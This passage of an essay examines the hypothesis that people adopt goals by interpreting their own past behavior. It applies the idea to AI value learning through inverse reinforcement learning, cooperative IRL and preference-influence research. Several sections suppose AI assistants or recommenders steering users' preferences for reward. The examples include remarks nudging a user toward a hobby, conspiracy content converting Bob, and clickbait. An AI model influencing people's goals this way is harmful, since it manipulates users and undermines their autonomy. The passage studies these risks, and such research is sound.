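The proposal also makes the weakest premise of the evolutionary argument, that genes can supply a general process for building goals, more plausible. If ordinary reasoning can build goals, selection only had to make people good at understanding things, which is useful for many other reasons.

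But the proposal doesn't replace the hypothesis, because it generalizes the inference claim and leaves the adoption claim unexplained. The reader's example starts with something the person already thinks shouldn't happen, so it is unsurprising that the conclusion matters to them. FIAT starts with behavior. Ordinary inference can take someone from "I run every morning" to "I must care about my health", but this is only a belief about themselves. A stranger who watched them run could come to the same belief without caring about anyone's health.

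Someone who agreed with the reader could answer that people consult such beliefs whenever they decide what to do. A runner who believes they care about their health will order the salad without separately adopting health as a goal. The two accounts would then differ over what happens when the belief turns out to be wrong. Suppose the runner realizes they only ever ran to meet a neighbor. If they merely believed they cared about their health, they should drop the belief and go back to ordering fries. If they had adopted health as a goal, they could keep it, because they now want to be healthy regardless of why they started running.

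### Monotheism, over-imitation and interpellation

One reader suggested that Jewish monotheism might be a historical case of FIAT. In the reader's account, the Jews slightly preferred one god among several until the Babylonians conquered them. They then reasoned that they must have insulted him by worshipping the others, so they banned that worship and erased explicit mentions of it from their scriptures. This doesn't fit FIAT very well. On Benson-Tilsen's account, people treat their past behavior as a less capable attempt at the new goal, but the Jews in this story condemn theirs. They also impute the goal to God, to explain a disaster, much as the girl in Peterson's example imputes one to her mother.

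The same reader asked about over-imitation, the human tendency to copy even actions that plainly contribute nothing, such as tapping a box before opening it. Perhaps children copy the tap because they assume it has a hidden reason, and FIAT happens when they think about their own past in the same way. The test for raw copying would help check this. If an experimenter made tapping impossible, a child who had assumed a reason might look for another way to achieve whatever the tap was for.

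Another reader was reminded of interpellation, the philosopher Louis Althusser's term for the way people become subjects through how others address them. In his best-known example, a police officer shouts "Hey, you there!" and whoever turns around has accepted being the one addressed. As in FIAT, people come to fit an interpretation of themselves, but in interpellation that interpretation comes from someone else. A girl whose teachers keep calling her responsible may start to act responsibly without drawing any conclusion from her own behavior.

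### Value systematization

*Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a similar process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo writes mainly about how AI systems' values might change, but his clearest examples are human. Someone with many separate concerns about people harming nature comes to identify as an environmentalist, and a child who wants to win games grows up to want large-scale achievements. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mostly about maximizing welfare.

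According to Ngo, value systematization involves a tradeoff between simplicity and *conservatism*, meaning preserving the values and goals one already has. FIAT has a similar constraint, but the new goal has to make sense of past behavior, whether or not values produced it. This difference matters most at the beginning of life. Ngo defines values as concepts that an agent considers desirable in themselves. A baby turning away from something hot has no such concept, so value systematization can't explain where the baby's first values come from.

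In adults, it is much harder to tell whether someone is adopting a fictitious goal or organizing values they already have. By the time a person fears death, they probably already think that illness, injury and loneliness are bad. Avoiding death could be a broader value that covers all of these, in which case the person would be organizing real values without a fictitious goal.

Ngo also describes the reverse process, *value concretization*, in which a broad value becomes narrower. He imagines an AI system that values resources in general and is then trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. Wanting money would earn as much reward as wanting resources, and if the narrower value were also simpler, the broader one might disappear. A person could come to want money for its own sake in a similar way, without ever having interpreted their earning and saving.

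One commenter on Ngo's essay asked why anyone would exchange their values for simpler ones. Someone who cares about three things might find a single principle behind them and use it as a shortcut, but they would still care about the three things and would occasionally check that the shortcut was serving them. This commenter had once sketched a model very close to Benson-Tilsen's evolutionary argument. In that model, training first gives a mind habits that each work only in their own context, and then a drive to figure out what it was optimized for and do that. The commenter later preferred a simpler explanation, that people who often think about large groups turn "I like Bob and Alice" into "I like people" to save effort, and gradually forget that it was a shortcut.

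Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to preserve. For example, someone may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, wrong to push a person onto the tracks, and morally irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. These views give no clear answer when they conflict, so the person has a reason to revise them. He agreed that forgetting probably also plays a part.

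The commenter's question is a bigger problem for FIAT in later rounds than in infancy, when there are no considered values to protect. A parent who saves for a child's education already has a goal that explains the saving, so it isn't clear why they would impute another. Forgetting the original goal seems at least as good an explanation of how the money becomes an end in itself. One could test the two explanations by reminding the parent what the money was for. A parent who had only forgotten should become more willing to spend it on the child, while the reminder should have less effect on one who had adopted having money as a goal.

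Ngo points out that people rarely feel an urge to systematize outside morality, for instance in their taste in food. Another commenter suspects that even the moral urge may be a habit that educated Westerners picked up from scientific thinking, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that educated people were more inclined than working-class people to ask for justifications and to base morality on harm. If so, the wish for explicit, unified principles probably didn't come from natural selection. This is only a partial objection to FIAT, because FIAT can work on small stretches of behavior and without anyone noticing.

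Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter compared moral judgment to chess, where experts' rules become more fine-grained and full of exceptions as they improve. This counts against the idea that values become simpler, but not against Benson-Tilsen's expectation that they become more coherent, because a chess player can waste fewer moves while following rules that are increasingly hard to state.

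## What it would mean for learning human values

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system find out what people value instead of giving it a fixed goal. Most methods infer what people want from what they do or say. If people make some of their goals by interpreting their own behavior, these methods will sometimes look for a goal that does not exist yet.

Benson-Tilsen himself draws few conclusions about learning human values. He ends with open questions, including by what criterion people do or should choose among interpretations, and how a fictitious goal differs from a real one that is tacit, secret or incompetently pursued. Any consequences for AI systems therefore come from combining his hypothesis with other people's research, and they hold only if the hypothesis is at least partly true.

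### Many goals for the same behavior

An observer who infers someone's goals from their behavior faces the same problem as a person who infers their own goals that way. A key difficulty, identified by Ng and Russell (2000) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that many different rewards can make the same behavior optimal. In the trivial case, a reward that is the same for every outcome makes all behavior optimal.

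Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing one reward, and they chose the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For the commuter who walks past two cafés to reach a third, the rule favors coffee as the goal if a longer and prettier route was available, because someone who loved walking should have taken it. A person could apply the same rule to themselves and impute whichever goal makes their past behavior look most worthwhile. But the rule is only a heuristic, and there is no evidence that people use it.

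The problem gets worse if the person might be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behavior and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner connects the two, so even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward.

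Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't settle what they value, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts as they do. In another, they value each action only because it is the one they take. Any sensible explanation is also about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite and consistently acts against that goal. A chess champion, for example, might be trying to lose but choosing moves that help them win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Behavior alone can't supply these. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

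The FIAT process assumes that past behavior was a less capable attempt at something, which rules out the explanation that the person wanted nothing. Yet on Benson-Tilsen's account, that explanation is roughly right for a baby turning away from something hot. The growing child replaces it with a less accurate explanation, then makes the new one accurate by acting on it.

The assumption still doesn't select a single goal, though other knowledge can narrow the options. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misjudged what is in the can. If we know he hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation. People interpreting their own past could likewise favor goals that fit what they already want. This would help an adult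 more than a small child, who has few goals to compare.

### When the answer becomes true

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that someone has spent three Saturdays at a nearby marsh with a borrowed camera and no particular aim. Goal A is to become a good photographer, and goal B is to get to know the local birds. Someone with either goal would have spent each of those Saturdays this way with probability 0.8, so the three visits together have a probability of about 0.51 under both. An observer who started with a belief of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, perhaps because photography is the more common hobby, would have no reason to change these numbers after the three visits, or after a hundred more like them.

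The visitor then looks back, decides that they must care about photography, and adopts A. On each of the next two Saturdays, they can attend a photography workshop or a talk on bird calls, and they choose the workshop both times. This choice has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, so each workshop multiplies the odds on A by four. The odds rise from 3:2 to 24:1, and the observer's belief in A rises to 0.96. If the visitor had adopted B and gone to two bird talks, the observer's belief in B would have risen from 0.4 to about 0.91.

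The observer ends up right either way. But at the start there was no fact about whether the visitor wanted A or B, so the 0.6 makes sense only as a forecast of which goal they would adopt, not as a belief about what they wanted at the time.

The numbers would be the same if the visitor had tacitly wanted to be a photographer all along, but then the observer would have discovered a goal that already existed. When the goal is fictitious, like a preference created by a choice-blindness experiment, there is no existing goal to discover, so the observer can only predict or influence which goal the person will form.

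An observer could try to tell the two cases apart by offering the workshop and the bird talk before the visitor has settled on anything. Someone who tacitly wants to be a photographer will choose the workshop with probability 0.8, and someone with no goal will presumably choose it about half the time. A single choice of the workshop is therefore only 1.6 times as likely if the visitor has the tacit goal, and five in a row are only about ten times as likely. By then the visitor has five Saturdays of photography to interpret, and may have adopted the goal the observer was testing for.

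Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still finding out what they want, but only in the tacit sense. In their example, a viewer tries many genres before finding that they like thrillers most, while a recommendation system tries to learn the viewer's taste. The viewer has a fixed true reward and learns about it by experiencing it. If the system can assume only that the viewer's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, it can learn which option is best but can't reliably learn how much the viewer values the others. With stronger assumptions about how the viewer learns and chooses, it can also learn those values from how often the viewer picks each option.

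These guarantees compare the system's estimates with the true reward. Suppose instead the viewer watched thrillers because the site listed them first, and then decided they were a thriller fan. The system might still predict the viewer's later choices well, but in the first weeks there would be no true preference for thrillers to check its estimates against.

### A human who doesn't know the answer

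*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward. What that reward depends on stays the same throughout the game, but only the human knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward by watching the human, who has a reason to teach it.

In one example, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A human who slightly prefers paperclips would make two paperclips if working alone. With the robot watching, they should make one paperclip and one staple, because 50 of each is worth more to them than 90 paperclips.

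But suppose the person has no preference and makes two paperclips because the wire was handy. The robot infers that the person prefers paperclips and makes 90. On the FIAT account, the person may look at the two paperclips and come to the same conclusion. The game assumes the human knows their own preference, but this person is guessing from the same evidence as the robot. Unlike the robot's guess, the person's can become their actual preference.

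The robot needs to know how good each outcome is, even if the fixed reward describes something deeper than the person's goals. A defender of the method could suggest that it describe how the person forms goals in any circumstances, for example, since that could stay the same while the goals change. But an account of how someone might come to like paperclips or staples doesn't settle which of them the robot should make.

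A wrong model of the person can also make inference misleading. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had a program infer their rewards. When the program assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior. It did better when its model included the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. With a correct model, some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did.

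This is a reason to model goal formation, even crudely. However, every simulated person had a true reward, and Chan and colleagues scored the program by how much probability it gave to that reward. This score cannot be calculated for the visitor's first three Saturdays at the marsh.

### Assistants that influence the answer

Unlike someone who only watches, an assistant that talks to a person may affect which goals they adopt. Suppose an assistant notices the user's visits to the marsh and remarks that they seem to be getting serious about photography. If the assistant is 60% confident, this is a reasonable guess. But the remark itself might raise the chance that the user adopts photography as a goal to 90%. A company that measured the assistant's accuracy by what users did later would then be rewarding it for steering them.

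Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that even asking people about their preferences helps form them. In the research they review, choices change preferences most often when the preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, as the marsh visitor's were. They propose that designers limit how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. One limit would apply to conflict between a person's short-term wants and their longer-term commitments and values, and another to how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish that things had gone differently.

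If FIAT is right, a system could satisfy both limits too easily. The process tends to make behavior more coherent whichever goal a person adopts, and people usually approve of goals they have adopted. A user may have little inner conflict and no regrets whether the assistant nudged them into photography or birdwatching. Kanwal and Tran also want to protect people's beliefs from distortion. That would rule out lying to users about their past, but the remark about photography isn't clearly a lie.

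Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a mathematical model in which people's preferences change and an AI system can influence how. The designer has to decide which version of a person should judge the result. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first time, Bob objects and the system loses 100 points. But the showing turns him into a believer, so each later one gains the system 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, its total is positive by the third showing. If only Bob's final views count, converting him raises the score immediately.

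Judging by initial views would protect Bob, but it can keep other people stuck in theirs. A therapy chatbot that keeps serving a client's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts, and each either encouraged influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the system couldn't act in many situations.

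The marsh visitor is a harder case than Bob because they have no initial preference between A and B, and their final preference will probably favor whichever goal the assistant encouraged. The most cautious of the eight approaches allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might come to have. The assistant couldn't book a photography workshop, because the visitor might become a birdwatcher who would rather have the Saturday free. But even if the assistant does nothing, the visitor may still take up photography because the camera's owner asks how the pictures are coming along.

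### How long a fixed reward will do

Someone building an assistant could reply that most goals change slowly. If a user wants a thriller tonight, the assistant doesn't need to know how they came to like thrillers. It can treat their taste as fixed for the evening. FIAT is compatible with this, because adopted goals usually last, and an adult should have many that are stable enough for everyday requests.

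The approximation fails when a person hasn't settled on a goal, however short the period. It also fails when a quick decision has lasting effects. A student may choose a degree in an hour, but the choice affects which goals they form over the next four years.

Influence over short periods can also accumulate. A music service might estimate a listener's taste correctly every week and play music that fits it. But each week's listening gives the listener more evidence about what kind of music they love, and after a year the service may have helped create the taste it was estimating.

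Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems that plan only a short way ahead. Such systems can't learn to influence people in ways that take longer than the planning period, and some other kinds of influence won't be rewarded in time. But clickbait is rewarded at once, and a short-sighted system doesn't account for the trust it will lose later. Regularly relearning people's preferences may not help either, because people whose preferences the system has already changed may sincerely report the new ones.

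The simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) are more encouraging about relearning. The more closely assistants stuck to users' past preferences, the worse off the population was, but rapid updating could offset some of the harm. Rapid updating would also help an assistant keep up with goals users recently adopted, though it wouldn't show which of those goals the assistant had caused.

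### Learning goals or learning how they form

A designer therefore has to decide what the system should learn. The easier option is the goals a person has now. These are enough for many purposes, even in situations the person has never considered. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because it would threaten their health. FIAT gives no reason to doubt this, since an aversion to pain is inborn. But a system that has learned only a person's present goals can't help them much where they haven't formed a goal, and it won't detect when it is forming one for them.

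The other option is to learn how the user forms goals, including which of their own actions they notice and which interpretations they favor. Such a system might predict that a remark about photography would push the user toward photography, and so mention the birds as well. It could also say only that the user has been to the marsh three times and let them decide what that means. However, the same knowledge would make the system much better at manipulation. And if a user would be equally happy as a photographer or a birdwatcher, the designer can't determine from how they form goals which one to encourage, or whether to encourage either. The designer would also need a normative assumption about which ways of acquiring a goal are acceptable.

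### A program that inferred its own goals

In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) describe a simple program they built that infers goals from its own behavior. Its *executor* follows instructions for stacking three blocks and has no representation of a goal. Its *observer* watches the executor and works out what goal that behavior could have served. Its *adopter* uses this goal to guide later behavior. The researchers write that, for their purposes, it doesn't matter whether the program really has goals, as long as it comes to see itself as having them. This is very close to the FIAT hypothesis.

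Unlike Benson-Tilsen's proposal, the program has an explicit selection criterion. It recorded 120 runs from different starting positions, ignored facts that never changed, and kept whatever was true at the end of every run. It inferred that the goal was to have block A on block B, block B on block C, and nothing on top of A. The last part is doubtful because the top block of a finished stack never has anything on it, and the program couldn't distinguish part of the goal from a side effect of reaching it. Botelho and colleagues suggest that the program could run experiments to find out, but they hadn't solved the problem.

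They then gave a planning algorithm the goal and what the program had learned about its own actions, and the program's behavior improved. In one run, the executor had moved block A onto B before moving it to an empty place on the table. The planner avoided such unnecessary moves. The program therefore became more coherent by adopting a goal it had imputed to itself.

But the goal seems closer to a tacit one than a fictitious one, because programmers had written the executor to stack blocks and the observer recovered the purpose they had built in. The observer also knew when each run had ended, and every run ended in success. People's lives aren't divided into runs with known outcomes, so the marsh visitor would have to decide whether a Saturday with the camera had achieved anything.

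The adopter was also a small, exploratory part of the work, and the program used its goal only to do the same job more efficiently. It didn't start to protect finished stacks, for example, or look back on its new behavior and infer a further goal. A closer model of FIAT would start with several pushes that the programmers hadn't designed to serve a common purpose. Researchers could then see what goal the program imputed to itself, and whether it began to pursue that goal in ways none of the original pushes would have produced.
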